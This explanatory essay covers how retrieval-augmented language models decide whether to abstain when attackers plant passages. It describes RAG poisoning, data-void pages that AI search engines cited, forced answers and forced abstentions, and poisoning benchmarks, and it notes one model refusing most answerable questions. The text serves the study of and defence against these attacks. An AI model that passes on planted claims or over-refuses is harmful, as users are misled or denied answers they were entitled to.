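# Reliable abstention when an attacker controls the evidence

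## What is abstention, and how can an attacker reach it through the evidence?

Abstention is a question-answering system's choice not to answer. The system outputs "I don't know" or hands the question to a person instead of guessing. This matters for language models because they can produce a fluent sentence about almost anything, including things that never happened. *AbstentionBench* (2025), a benchmark of questions that models ought to decline, defines abstention broadly. It counts a response as an abstention if the response expresses ignorance or high uncertainty, or points out a problem with the question, but not if it answers the question as written without enough of a caveat.

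Many systems now use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software fetches texts relevant to the question and a language model writes its answer from them rather than from memory. Companies use RAG to build chatbots that answer from their own files, and the search modes of ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity use it to answer from the web. RAG should reduce guessing, since the model can abstain when the texts don't support an answer. It also gives whoever writes the texts some influence over whether the model abstains.

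### One question through a RAG system

In *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs*, Guerra, Jobe and colleagues (2026) invented a claim that many small aircraft at the 2026 Singapore Airshow had all-red paint, then asked three commercial systems why.

A basic RAG system handles the question in two stages, retrieval and then generation. Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, write the whole process as one expression, which in slightly simplified notation is:

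R = LLM(p, q, E_k(q, D))

Here q is the question and D is the database of texts. A retriever converts q into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and compares it with the embedding of every text in D. E_k(q, D) is the "top k", the k texts whose embeddings are most similar to that of q. The model receives these texts and the question under a system prompt p, the developer's standing instructions, and generates the response R. In a system built to abstain, p includes an instruction to answer from the texts and to output "I don't know" if they don't contain the answer.

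If D holds only honest pages, the top five for the airshow question will describe the show and its aircraft, and none will explain the made-up colour scheme. The model should answer "I don't know" or, better, say that there is no sign of such a scheme. An attacker who adds texts to D changes one term of the expression without changing the model, the prompt or the question.

To abstain correctly, a model must judge whether its context contains enough to answer the question (an answerability judgment). A plain RAG system has no separate component for this, so any such judgment happens during the same text generation that produces the answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) examines reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, and concludes that they may recognise a question as unanswerable but still lack the confidence to abstain. Planted text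 might therefore work either by corrupting the judgment or by leaving it intact and changing whether the model acts on it.

A system can abstain for different reasons. Often the evidence is missing, as with the red aircraft. Sometimes the passages contain an answer but are unreliable, because they contradict one another or all trace back to a single unknown website. Sometimes the evidence is fine but answering seems unsafe, as with a question about how to make a poison. An attacker can imitate or hide each of these conditions by supplying invented evidence where there was none, contradicting genuine passages so that they look doubtful, or adding text that makes a harmless question look dangerous. A user who sees only "I don't know" can't tell which of these happened.

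### Thresholds, answer rate, selective risk and calibration

Many systems decide whether to answer by computing a confidence score between 0 and 1 for a draft answer. They release the answer if the score reaches a threshold and abstain otherwise. Developers choose the threshold using a calibration set, which consists of held-out questions with known answers. Models also behave as if they had a threshold when nobody has set one. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) let models abstain freely on 1,000 questions and fitted the probability of abstention as a logistic function of confidence and question difficulty. It then derived the confidence level at which a model is equally likely to answer or abstain.

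An invented set of ten questions, with a threshold of 0.80, shows how the usual measures work.

| Question | Confidence | Passages contain the answer? | Draft answer right? | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 | yes | yes | answer |
| 2 | 0.94 | yes | yes | answer |
| 3 | 0.90 | yes | yes | answer |
| 4 | 0.86 | yes | no | answer |
| 5 | 0.82 | yes | yes | answer |
| 6 | 0.70 | yes | yes | abstain |
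| 7 | 0.60 | no | no | abstain |
| 8 | 0.50 | yes | yes | abstain |
| 9 | 0.40 | no | no | abstain |
| 10 | 0.30 | no | no | abstain |

The answer rate is the share of questions the system answers, here 5 of 10, or 50%. (Many papers call this share "coverage", but that word has a different technical meaning in conformal prediction, a family of statistical guarantees.) Selective risk is the share of the system's answers that are wrong. The system got only question 4 wrong, so selective risk is 1 in 5, or 20%. If the threshold is lowered to 0.50, the system also answers questions 6, 7 and 8, which raises the answer rate to 80% and selective risk to 2 in 8, or 25%. With no threshold, the system answers every question and gets 40% wrong.

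If we treat the choice to answer or abstain as the answerability judgment, the system gets eight of the ten right. It correctly declines questions 7, 9 and 10, but it also declines 6 and 8, whose answers were in the passages. A correct answerability judgment doesn't guarantee a correct answer. On question 4, the passages contained the answer, but the model misread them.

Calibration is how closely confidence scores match actual results. In a calibrated system, about 90% of answers with a score near 0.9 are right. The five highest scores in the table average 0.90, but only 80% of those drafts are right. The five lowest average 0.50, and 40% are right. The system is therefore overconfident by ten percentage points in both groups. This matters less for abstention than it seems to, because subtracting 0.10 from every score and moving the threshold to 0.70 would calibrate the system in both groups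 without changing which five questions it answers. Selective risk depends on whether right answers score higher than wrong ones and whether the threshold is well placed between them. In practice, a developer needs far more than ten questions to choose a good threshold, and future questions need to resemble the ones used to choose it.

### What the attacker can write, know and control

A threat model describes what an attacker can do. Here, the attacker's main ability is to get a planted passage (a document the attacker wrote or altered) into the database and from there into the top k.

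On the open web, that takes very little effort. Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, tried to open accounts and post on 22 publishing sites connected to the domains that AI search engines cite. Fifteen sites had low or medium barriers to both, and 18 published posts within minutes or with no visible review. In a separate test, eight of ten AI search engines cited the researchers' posts about an invented concept within a week. The team also paid a commercial vendor $14 to promote a made-up research topic. The vendor put out 13 posts, and one search engine cited a post from the campaign within an hour. This was a single purchase, so it doesn't show how often such campaigns work.

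Attackers can reach other databases by different routes. Zhang and colleagues give the example of an attacker who edits Wikipedia pages before a developer copies them into a database. A shop's AI assistant that draws on customer reviews is open to anyone who can leave a review, and a company chatbot is open to anyone who can save a file to the shared drive. Attackers can also reach AI agents, which carry out tasks over many steps, through the agents' stored memories and the messages they receive from other agents. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes several attacks that plant records in an agent's memory to influence what it later retrieves, plans and does.

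Attackers also differ in what they know. In the attacks that Zhang and colleagues compare, the attacker never sees the model's internal parameters, but sometimes has a copy of the retriever and sometimes knows the exact question in advance. Knowing the question makes the attack much easier, because a planted passage has to rank in the top k and then change the output. Pereira, Maia and colleagues (2026), in *Influence Factors on RAG Poisoning*, open each planted passage with a sentence containing the question and the false answer so that it ranks high enough. An attacker who doesn't know the question must write for a whole topic. Of the 64 attack studies in the survey by Xu and colleagues, 31 examine attacks with broad aims of this sort, such as influencing every future question about an entity or extracting unknown records. Only 2 of the 56 defence studies address such an attacker, so most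 published defences have faced only attackers with a fixed list of targets.

An attacker's influence on the answer depends on how many of the k retrieved passages they control, not on how many documents they plant. Liu and colleagues put 40 posts on their own WordPress site, and no search engine cited any of them within a week, while a single article on a site that the search engines favoured did better than 20 posts elsewhere. Formal guarantees therefore specify a corruption budget, the largest number of retrieved passages that the attacker may control while the guarantee still holds. With k = 5 and a budget of one, the guarantee no longer holds if the attacker controls two of the five passages.

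An attacker's options also depend on timing. A developer typically sets the threshold once and leaves it in place for weeks or months. An attacker who was active before then may have contaminated the calibration set. One who arrives later and has access to the public interface can revise a passage against the fixed threshold until the system stops abstaining. The developer's measurement of selective risk applies to questions with honest passages, so it does not cover passages that an attacker has manipulated.

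This attacker cannot change the model's weights, the system prompt or the user's question. The planted text may be an ordinary false claim, or it may include instructions to the model (prompt injection), such as an order to ignore the other documents.

### Forced answers and forced abstentions

Planted text can make a model answer wrongly when it should abstain (a forced answer) or decline a question it could have answered correctly (a forced abstention). Xu and colleagues describe the broader aims behind these failures in standard computer security terms. Attacks on integrity make a system produce content the attacker chooses, and attacks on availability stop it from serving legitimate users.

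Zhang and colleagues define the corresponding attacks by their target output. A targeted poisoning attack succeeds when the system returns an answer the attacker chose in advance, such as "Tim Cook" when asked who runs OpenAI. This covers more than forced answers, because it includes cases where the honest passages supported a correct answer that the model should have given. A denial-of-service attack succeeds when the system refuses to answer a chosen question. A trigger-based version aims to make it refuse every question that contains a certain word, such as a company's name.

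People who want forced answers mostly want to promote a product or a story. Guerra and colleagues imagine a fraudster who coins a name for a worthless children's supplement, publishes the only pages about it, and waits for parents to ask a chatbot whether it is safe. Some groups only want to spoil AI products. According to the AdNews trade-press article *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026), planted misinformation once led DuckDuckGo's AI search summary to report that Donald Trump had died of rabies. Forced abstentions help someone who benefits when a system doesn't answer, such as a manufacturer that wants to keep customers from hearing about a recall, or a competitor that wants a rival's assistant to look useless.

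The ten-question example shows why it is risky to watch only one of these failures. If an attacker plants a page that invents an answer to question 9 and raises its confidence from 0.40 to 0.95, the system gives six answers, two of them wrong, and selective risk rises from 20% to 33%. If the attacker instead contradicts the honest evidence on question 2, its confidence drops from 0.94 to 0.35 and the system gives four answers, one of them wrong. Selective risk rises to 25% because the system gives one fewer correct answer, even though it makes no new mistake. If the attacker does both, the system still answers five questions, so the answer rate stays at 50% while selective risk doubles to 40%.

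A higher abstention rate under attack is also ambiguous by itself, because an abstention may be a sensible refusal to trust a suspicious passage or the loss of an answer that the honest passages supported. Pereira and colleagues sort responses to poisoned contexts into abstentions, correct answers and manipulated answers, which doesn't separate these two cases. In their experiment with two models and 100 pairs of questions, raising the number of retrieved passages (k) from two to five made a planted passage about nine percentage points more likely to reach the context, yet the models abstained about five points less often.

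### The red aircraft

The airshow question was one of 56 that Guerra and colleagues built around "data voids", topics on which the web has little or no reliable content. Before publishing anything, they put 23 of the questions to ChatGPT. It denied the invented claim in 17 cases and related it to some real concept in the other six. They then published one web page for each topic, written like a normal article, with no hidden instructions. The airshow page credited a fictional Professor Benji Nato with discovering that red stands out best in humid haze.

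Twenty-five days later, the team collected 504 responses from ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro, asking each question in neutral, excited and sceptical tones. The planted page appeared in 31% of them. For the airshow question, six of nine responses cited the page and two more listed it as a source. Placement made the largest difference. Pages on new sites that the researchers left for search engines to find never appeared, while Gemini picked up pages on a well-established domain 78% of the time.

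The 31% includes responses that only listed a link and responses that warned the reader, so it is not a rate of forced answers. Of the 149 responses that used or cited the planted content, 40 (26.8%) carried a warning or some hedging. The other 109, or 22% of all responses, passed on the invented content without expressing doubt, which gives a closer estimate of the forced-answer rate. A sceptical tone made warnings more common but did not reliably keep the page out of the answer.

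Invented topics are easier for an attacker to exploit, because no legitimate pages compete with the planted one. Liu and colleagues posted about a concept they had made up and about a matter of opinion that people had already discussed widely. Once a search engine had begun to cite their posts, it cited them in 63% of later responses about the invented concept, but in only 19% of those about the matter of opinion.

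## When should a model abstain, and what changes when the evidence may be planted?

A threshold of 0.80 can look arbitrary, but a developer can derive it from how bad a wrong answer is compared with no answer. Suppose a correct answer costs nothing, a wrong answer costs 1 and an abstention costs c. Let p be the probability that the system's draft answer is right, given the question and the passages. Answering then costs 1 − p on average and abstaining costs c, so the system should answer only when

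1 − p ≤ c, which is the same as p ≥ 1 − c.

With c = 0.2, the system should answer only if it is at least 80% likely to be right. This is Chow's rule, after C. K. Chow, who worked on character recognition in the 1950s. Following it gives the lowest expected loss on every question, so no rule that uses the same information has a lower average loss.

With only two possible answers, c has to lie between 0 and 1/2, as Kato, Cui and Fukuhara (2020) explain in *ATRO*. The likelier answer is right at least half the time, so the system has no reason to abstain if c is 1/2 or more. If c is 0, it loses nothing by abstaining on everything. With open-ended questions, abstaining can make sense at a higher c, because the best of many candidate answers may be only 30% likely. Guessing then has an expected loss of 0.7, so abstaining is better even at c = 0.6.

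The rule also links the error rate to the abstention rate. Answers exactly at the threshold are wrong with probability c, so if a developer lowers the threshold slightly, about a fraction c of the extra answers will be wrong. Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, showed that an optimal system's error rate can be calculated from how often it abstains at each threshold, so in principle the developer wouldn't need any labelled answers.

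All of this assumes p is the real probability, but a system only has an estimate. Small errors in the estimate do little harm. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) applies the same kind of threshold to the steps of a language model's reasoning and shows that an estimate within ε of the truth adds a loss of order ε. A small error changes the decision only when p is close to the threshold, where answering and abstaining have nearly the same expected loss. Larger errors matter more. *Multiple Reject Thresholds*, a paper on classifying remote-sensing images, shows that Chow's rule stops being optimal when the estimated probabilities are wrong, and recommends a separate threshold for each class. Neither result covers an attacker who tries to make the estimate badly wrong on particular questions.

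### Choosing a threshold without naming a cost

Often nobody can say what c is. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, give the example of an autopilot that hands control back to the driver, where it is hard to quantify how bad either kind of mistake is. A developer can instead set a maximum selective risk and have the model answer as many questions as that limit allows. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) calls this the bounded-improvement model, as opposed to the cost-based model behind Chow's rule.

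The standard definitions come from El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*. They describe a system as a pair of functions: f produces an answer, and g equals 1 if the system releases the answer and 0 if it abstains. Then

answer rate = E[g(X)]

selective risk = E[ℓ(f(X), Y) · g(X)] / E[g(X)]

where X is the input, Y is the correct answer, ℓ is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, and E is an average over P, the distribution that inputs and correct answers come from. El-Yaniv and Wiener call the answer rate "coverage", so the literature speaks of a risk-coverage trade-off. Each threshold gives one point on a curve, like the pairs of answer rate and risk worked out earlier for the ten-question system.

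In *Ask for More Than Bayes Optimal*, Ndaoud, Radchenko and Rava (2024) find that the lowest achievable error rate never rises as a system abstains more. Abstaining can take a classifier below the Bayes error rate, the lowest possible for a classifier that must answer everything. In their example with two overlapping groups, a classifier can keep its error rate at 1% however much the groups overlap, by abstaining more as the overlap grows.

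El-Yaniv and Wiener were particularly interested in the end of the curve where the system makes no errors. Their strategy keeps every rule from a known set that fits the training examples, and answers only where all those rules give the same answer. Suppose the truth is a cut-off at 5, with smaller numbers negative and larger ones positive, and the training examples are 3 (negative) and 7 (positive). Any cut-off between 3 and 7 fits, so the system answers outside that range and abstains inside it. Its answers can't be wrong, because the true cut-off is one of those that fit.

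That guarantee holds for any test inputs if the training labels are correct, but the answer rate depends on where the test inputs come from. For a finite set of rules, El-Yaniv and Wiener prove that the share of abstentions shrinks in proportion to 1/m as the number of training examples m grows, provided that the test inputs come from the same distribution as the training inputs. An attacker who chooses the test inputs could send only numbers near 5 and make the classifier abstain every time. Later work on arbitrary test inputs starts from this problem. An attacker who can add one false training example does more damage. If the training set also lists 4 as positive, the remaining cut-offs all lie between 3 and 4, so the classifier wrongly labels 4.5 positive instead of abstaining. Planted passages are closer to this second attack because they corrupt the evidence the system uses to answer.

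Real labels contain mistakes, so practical systems accept some risk and try to bound it. The procedure of Geifman and El-Yaniv starts with a trained classifier, a confidence score, a target risk and m labelled examples. It sorts the examples by confidence and runs a binary search over thresholds. At each threshold, it counts the n examples that the system would answer and the e answers among them that are wrong, and solves this equation for b:

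Σ (from j = 0 to e) of C(n, j) · b^j · (1 − b)^(n − j) = δ/k

Here C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j items from n, δ is the acceptable probability that the guarantee fails, and k is the number of thresholds in the search, about log₂ m. The solution b is a pessimistic estimate of the risk. If the true risk were b, the system would make e or fewer errors only with probability δ/k. If b is below the target, the search tries a lower threshold, and otherwise a higher one. With probability at least 1 − δ, the final system's selective risk is at most the b computed for its threshold.

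The bound is loose when the sample is small. The ten-question system got one of its five answers wrong, and the 95% bound on its risk is 66% for a single threshold fixed in advance. With about 5,000 images from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, Geifman and El-Yaniv could guarantee an error rate of at most 1% with 99.9% confidence. Their system answered 79% of the test images and got 0.92% of those wrong. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, it answered only 21% with a 2% target.

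The proof requires the labelled examples and the future inputs to be independent draws from the same distribution P. The experiments met this requirement because the researchers split a standard dataset at random, chose the threshold on one half and tested it on the other. (Conformal thresholds rest on a related assumption, exchangeability.) In a RAG system, the input is the question together with its passages, so an attacker who plants passages changes P even if users go on asking the same questions. Suppose a developer has shown that selective risk is at most 2%, and an attacker then forces wrong answers on 5% of the questions that the system answers. Selective risk is then 100% on the attacked questions and, if the other answers are still wrong 2% of the time, 6.9% overall.

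### How much should the possibility of planting lower confidence?

Take a question with two candidate answers, A and B, that are equally likely before the system retrieves anything. An honest passage names the true answer 90% of the time. The system retrieves one passage, which names A. By Bayes' rule,

P(A is true | passage names A) = (0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.9.

Suppose an attacker writes a share r of the passages that the system retrieves, and always names the false answer in them. A passage names the true answer only if the attacker didn't write it and it is correct, which happens with probability 0.9(1 − r). Otherwise it names the false one. The same calculation gives a justified confidence of 0.9(1 − r).

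| Attacker's share r | Justified confidence | Average cost of answering | Best action if c = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.10 | answer |
| 0.05 | 0.855 | 0.145 | answer |
| 1/9 | 0.80 | 0.20 | either |
| 0.3 | 0.63 | 0.37 | abstain |
| 4/9 | 0.50 | 0.50 | abstain |

The passage is identical in every row. At r = 0.3, a system whose developer calibrated it on honest passages still has 0.9 confidence, so it answers, with an average loss of 0.37 instead of the 0.2 it would lose by abstaining. A system that takes r into account always abstains, and gives up the 63% of answers that would have been right. An attacker who controls more than a ninth of the passages therefore causes either wrong answers or lost answers, depending on whether the system accounts for the attack.

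More passages help only if the attacker doesn't control them together. Suppose the system retrieves three passages that all name A. If none are planted and their errors are independent, the justified confidence is 0.999. If each passage independently has a 30% chance of being planted, it is 0.83, which is still enough to answer. But if there is a 30% chance that the attacker planted all three and otherwise none are planted, it is 0.63, the same as with one passage. An attacker who has worked out how to rank for a question can usually plant several pages as easily as one, so I'd treat the last case as the realistic one.

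Because r counts retrieved passages, it can be far larger than the attacker's share of the database. A page that repeats the terms of a question can push honest evidence out of the top k, as *Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning* (2026) describes.

The example also treats planting as a matter of chance. Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, separates noise, where chance decides which examples an adversary can alter, from poisoning, where the adversary has a budget and picks the targets. By that definition r is a noise rate, but most attackers on RAG systems are poisoners. r might average 0.001 across all questions but be close to 1 on the one question a fraudster cares about. A developer who applied the average to every question would trust the passages for that one far too much.

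A developer also can't easily estimate r from how often the system abstains, because a jump in abstentions could mean either an attack or a broken retriever. *In RAG We Trust?* (2026) found that abstentions rose as the researchers corrupted more of the context, but that merely irrelevant context also led to abstention 100% of the time.

### Two worlds with the same context

Even a model that reads passages perfectly can't always tell planted evidence from honest evidence if it sees only the question and the retrieved context. Suppose that in an honest world, with no attacker, the true answer is B and the retriever returns a context that supports B. In an attacked world, the true answer is A, but an attacker has written exactly the same context. A rule that uses only the question and the context must behave the same way in both worlds. If it answers B, it is right in the honest world and wrong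 in the attacked one. If it abstains, it avoids the error but loses a correct answer in the honest world.

Randomising doesn't help. If the rule answers B with probability a, it is wrong in the attacked world with probability at least a and fails to give the right answer in the honest world with probability 1 − a, so the two failure probabilities add up to at least 1. If the imitation is imperfect, they add up to at least 1 − d, where d is the total variation distance between the two worlds' contexts (the most that the probability of any set of contexts differs between the two worlds). If an attacker gets d down to 0.1, the failure probabilities add up to at least 0.9, whatever rule the developer chooses.

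Chow's rule still applies: if a context like this one comes from an attacked world with probability π, the system should answer B only when π is at most c. But π depends on how common such attacks are, and the context doesn't contain that information.

Learning theorists have used the same argument for decades. Diochnos gives a version of a theorem by Kearns and Li about a learner that needs an error rate below ε. Two candidate rules agree on a common input u and disagree on a rare input v, which appears with probability ε. An adversary can replace each training example with probability η, and always inserts v with the wrong label. Correctly labelled copies of v then appear at rate (1 − η)ε and mislabelled ones at rate η. When η = ε/(1 + ε), these rates are equal, so the training data look the same whichever rule is true, and more data won't help. If the learner needs an error rate below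 10%, an adversary who controls one example in eleven can defeat it.

The two-answer example has a similar breaking point at r = 4/9, where a passage names the true answer exactly half the time. Below that, a majority vote over enough independently written passages would reveal the truth, but at 4/9 no number of passages would be enough. Above 4/9, the attacker can use the excess share to write honest passages, which prevents the system from finding the truth by picking the minority answer. Diochnos also notes this move.

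In *Authentication over Arbitrarily Varying Channels with Causal Adversaries*, Bakshi, Dey and colleagues (2026) study an information-theoretic version of the problem, in which a receiver must either decode a message correctly or abstain by rejecting it, while an adversary interferes with the channel. Earlier work had shown that if the adversary can make any transmission look like an honest transmission of any other message (an "overwritable" channel), no code lets the receiver do this reliably at a positive rate. Bakshi and colleagues extend the result to an adversary who watches the channel's output. In their attack, the adversary waits until the message is partly guessable, then imitates a different one.

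They also prove that if the sender can randomise and the channel falls outside their version of the overwritable condition, the receiver can detect tampering and still get messages at the full rate possible with no adversary. I think this only partly carries over to RAG. The sender and receiver in the theorem agree on a code designed to make imitation hard, but people who write honest web pages have no such agreement with the systems that read them. The theorem also counts any rejection under attack as a success, but a rejection would help a manufacturer trying to hide a recall.

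Training has the same limit if the trainer can't tell the worlds apart either. *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026) uses the proof checker Lean to prove that a learning algorithm makes identical updates when its supervisor observes the same thing in both worlds. It concludes that feedback on text alone can't teach a model to separate grounded answers from fabricated ones in such cases.

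### What could break the tie

The argument covers rules that use only the question and the context, so a defense must either use something else as well or stop the attacker from producing the whole context. The red-aircraft page came close to a perfect imitation because no honest page competed with it. Even so, a real Professor Nato would probably have been mentioned on more than one website.

**Provenance**, meaning where a passage came from, is the most direct addition. In the two-answer example, a passage from an archive where the attacker's share is 0.02 justifies 0.88 confidence, while the same words from an open forum with a share of 0.3 justify 0.63. *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (2026) tested an agent memory that weights each claim by the reliability of its source. When the weights matched the sources' actual reliability, it scored 100, while a memory that kept only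 the latest claim scored 74.3. When every source had the same weight, it scored 67.1, below the latest-claim memory's 73.5. In another test, the system inferred reliability from phrasing, giving confident statements an average of 0.95 and hedged ones 0.23. Phrasing would be a poor defence against planted evidence, since an attacker can write confidently.

A model that can't tell which passages are planted can instead assume a limit on how much of the evidence the attacker controls, called a **corruption budget**. Suppose honest passages never err, four out of five name A, and the attacker controls at most one. Then A must be true, because otherwise all four passages naming it would have to be planted. *Robustly-reliable learners under poisoning attacks* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2022) develops this idea for training data. Its learner outputs each prediction with a number η, and the prediction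 is certain to be correct if the true rule belongs to the known set and the adversary has corrupted no more than a share η of the data. This holds even if the adversary aims all the corruption at one test case. The learner is confident only where all the low-error rules agree, and a matching lower bound shows that no learner can do better. The adversary can still force low-confidence predictions, and the data can't confirm that the assumed budget is right.

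**Memory** gives the system a starting belief that the attacker didn't write. If a model's closed-book answer (the one it gives without documents) is right with probability p, and a source that is right with probability s contradicts it, the model should switch only if s is greater than p. *Resist, Update, Reject* (Yang and Yeung, 2026) tested this rule on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. The model made the correct choice 64% of the time before training and 84% after training on examples that stated each source's reliability. Training that ignored reliability only made the model more or less deferential overall. As its acceptance of reliable sources rose from 0% to 97%, its rejection of worthless ones fell from 85% to 0%. The model trained on stated reliability relied on a figure in the source's own testimony, which an attacker could invent. Memory also helps least on recent or obscure topics,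 which are a main reason to use retrieval.

**Independent sources** can supply what the first search missed. In *Socrates-RAG*, Zhao, Zou and Liu (2026) built 48 fictional cases in which the first results supported a false answer and an official record elsewhere in the database contained the truth. Two defences that only filter or combine the passages already retrieved got none right. One answered wrongly in all 48 cases, and the other answered wrongly in 24 and abstained in 24. A system designed to identify the missing fact that would settle the dispute, and search for it, answered 45 correctly and gave no wrong answers, abstaining or failing on the other three. The same model using ordinary follow-up searches got 38 right and one wrong. Several pages copied from one source counted as one source. Every case included a decisive record that the search could find, and the attacker's pages did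 not adapt to the new searches. More searching would not help on a topic where the attacker has written everything.

**Later feedback** breaks the tie after the fact. *Adversarial Resilience against Clean-Label Attacks in Realizable and Noisy Settings* (Heinzler, 2025) analyses a learner that handles inputs one at a time and finds out the correct label after each. An adversary can insert any number of inputs but can't falsify the labels, and the learner isn't penalised for abstaining on the inserted ones. A RAG system could use feedback to lower its trust in a website whose claims turn out to be false. Someone would have to check those claims against a source the attacker can't edit, and the first users would get their answers before that feedback arrived.

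## Do language models abstain when a retrieved passage is false?

Language models usually abstain if a developer tells them to and the context contains nothing useful. *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) describes a test of three OpenAI models on 100 questions with no supporting passages. Without an instruction to abstain, the models answered every question. When instructed to abstain, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini abstained every time, and the older GPT-3.5-turbo abstained on 62 questions. A false passage is a harder test because it seems to contain an answer.

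*Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (Setiawan, 2026) introduces GRAB-RAG, a benchmark that compares missing and false evidence on the same questions. Three small models were instructed to abstain if the context wasn't enough. They answered at most 1% of the questions when the evidence was missing, but 41.6% on average when one of the five passages was false. Of those latter answers, 63% repeated the false detail.

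### The same questions with good, missing and false evidence

GRAB-RAG uses 500 questions from Natural Questions, a collection of real Google searches, and 500 from HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from two Wikipedia passages. The model always receives five passages, in one of four combinations:

- Supportive context fills all five slots with "gold" passages, the ones that the dataset lists as containing the answer. Each question has only one or two of these, so they repeat.
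- Degraded context has gold passages in three slots. The other two hold passages that the retriever ranked highly but that don't contain the answer.
- Missing context consists of five highly ranked passages without the answer.
- Misleading context has one gold passage, altered to support a wrong answer, and four passages without the answer.

The model should answer in the first two cases and abstain in the last two.

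Software makes each false passage by replacing the correct answer in a gold passage with something of the same type, such as another person's name or a year 10 to 30 years away. For example, one question asks who sang "I'm Gonna Run Away from You". The gold passage is about Tami Lynn, and the false version changes her name to Anne Archer. The software replaces every mention of the correct answer and then checks that none remain. It found a clean replacement for 532 of the 1,000 questions, and the comparison between missing and misleading context uses only those.

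Setiawan tried five policies for getting Phi-4-mini (3.8 billion parameters), Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B to abstain. The first was a prompt to answer only from the context, with no advice about when to abstain. The second added an instruction to abstain if the context didn't contain enough information. The third was a prompt to reason step by step about whether the context was sufficient. In the last two, the model also answered the question without any passages, and this closed-book answer served as a check.

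| Policy | Answered, evidence missing | Answered, one false passage | Answered, good evidence | Correct answers lost, good evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No advice on abstaining | 6% | 58.2% | 91.7% | 0.2% |
| Instruction to abstain | under 1% | 41.6% | 79.3% | 0% by definition |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 0% | 37.8% | 78.5% | 5.3% |
| Compare answer with memory | under 1% | 13.3% | 33.4% | 49.8% |
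| Compare passages with memory | under 1% | 14.0% | 54.7% | 31.0% |

Each figure is an average over the three models and two datasets. The last column gives the abstention rate under each of the other policies, counting only the questions that the model answered correctly from good evidence under the second policy.

Across all five policies, 59.6% of the answers given with a false passage repeated the planted detail, 36.2% were wrong in some other way, and 4.3% were correct. GRAB-RAG counts the correct answers as failures too, because nothing in the context supported them.

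The averages combine datasets with very different results. With the instruction to abstain, the models answered 63% of the Natural Questions items that came with a false passage, but only 20% of the HotpotQA ones. Setiawan suggests that changing a name in a HotpotQA passage often breaks the chain of facts, which a model may notice. A simpler explanation is that a HotpotQA question needs two passages, and the misleading context contains only one, in altered form. A model that abstained may just have noticed that the other was missing. The Natural Questions figure is therefore a better measure of what a false passage does.

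Even there, the models may not have recognised the passage as false when they abstained. Every passage in the supportive context backs up the answer, but only one does in the misleading context. GRAB-RAG has no condition with one honest passage among four unhelpful ones, so the models may sometimes have abstained because they had too little supporting evidence. Some of the altered passages were also easy to recognise as altered. Setiawan checked 200 of them and rated 13% as broken, including one that described a conflict between the Republic of Indonesia and Samuel Adams Brewery. An attacker who wrote the whole passage would be unlikely to leave such clues.

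### Why a sufficiency check can't catch a false passage

A model instructed to abstain must judge whether the context contains enough information. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines a question as having sufficient context if and only if there is a plausible answer to it given the information in the context. "Plausible" means that the answer could answer the question, so if the question asks for a birthplace, the answer should be a place.

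The definition doesn't require A′ to be true. Joren and colleagues left truth out on purpose, because a system in use has no answer key to check against. The passage about Anne Archer meets the definition as well as the original did. A model that judged sufficiency perfectly would therefore answer "Anne Archer", and improving this judgment would not protect it. Joren and colleagues found that Gemini 1.5 Pro labeled contexts as sufficient or insufficient with 93% accuracy on 115 difficult examples. This helps detect missing evidence, but a model labeling correctly would still mark a fluent false passage "sufficient".

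Contradictory context also counts as insufficient under this definition. If an attacker's page names Anne Archer, an honest page names Tami Lynn, and nothing resolves the conflict, a model that follows the definition should abstain. A planted page can therefore make a model answer when the page appears alone and abstain when it appears alongside honest evidence.

Joren and colleagues found that models had more trouble with missing evidence than GRAB-RAG suggests. When the context was insufficient, Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 often gave wrong answers instead of abstaining. GRAB-RAG probably made abstention easier, because its required output format listed "abstain" as an option under every policy, including the one with no advice on abstaining. Its instructions also told models to use only the passages. In Joren and colleagues' experiments, leading models still answered 35–62% of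 questions correctly with insufficient context, so always abstaining in those cases would have lost many correct answers. The researchers instead combined the sufficiency label with the model's confidence. Among the answers models gave, this raised the share that were correct by up to 2–10%, depending on the model.

Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *RefusalBench*, tested more than 30 models on other kinds of faulty context. They took questions that strong models could answer and used language models to introduce one of six defects:

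- ambiguous wording
- contradictory facts
- a missing fact
- a false premise in the question
- evidence at the wrong level of detail
- a request for an opinion or prediction that the facts can't settle

Each defect came in three levels of severity. The model should still answer at the mildest level, but at the other two it should refuse and name the defect. A refusal for the wrong reason counts as an error.

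Claude Sonnet 4 had the best refusal accuracy with a single document, at 73.0%, but its accuracy fell to 36.1% with several documents. DeepSeek-R1 did best with several documents, at 47.4%. These models are from 2025, so the scores don't show what current ones can do. Scoring refusals alone can also hide excessive refusal. In the single-document test, GPT-4o missed only 4.3% of the cases that called for a refusal, but it also refused more than 60% of the questions it should have answered.

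None of the six defects is a single fluent passage that gives a false answer. Contradiction comes closest, but there the text contains both claims, such as a revenue of $10 million and the same revenue given as $12 million. A model could therefore score perfectly on Muhamed and colleagues' test and still repeat a false passage's claim to the user, such as that Anne Archer sang the song.

### Does step-by-step reasoning help?

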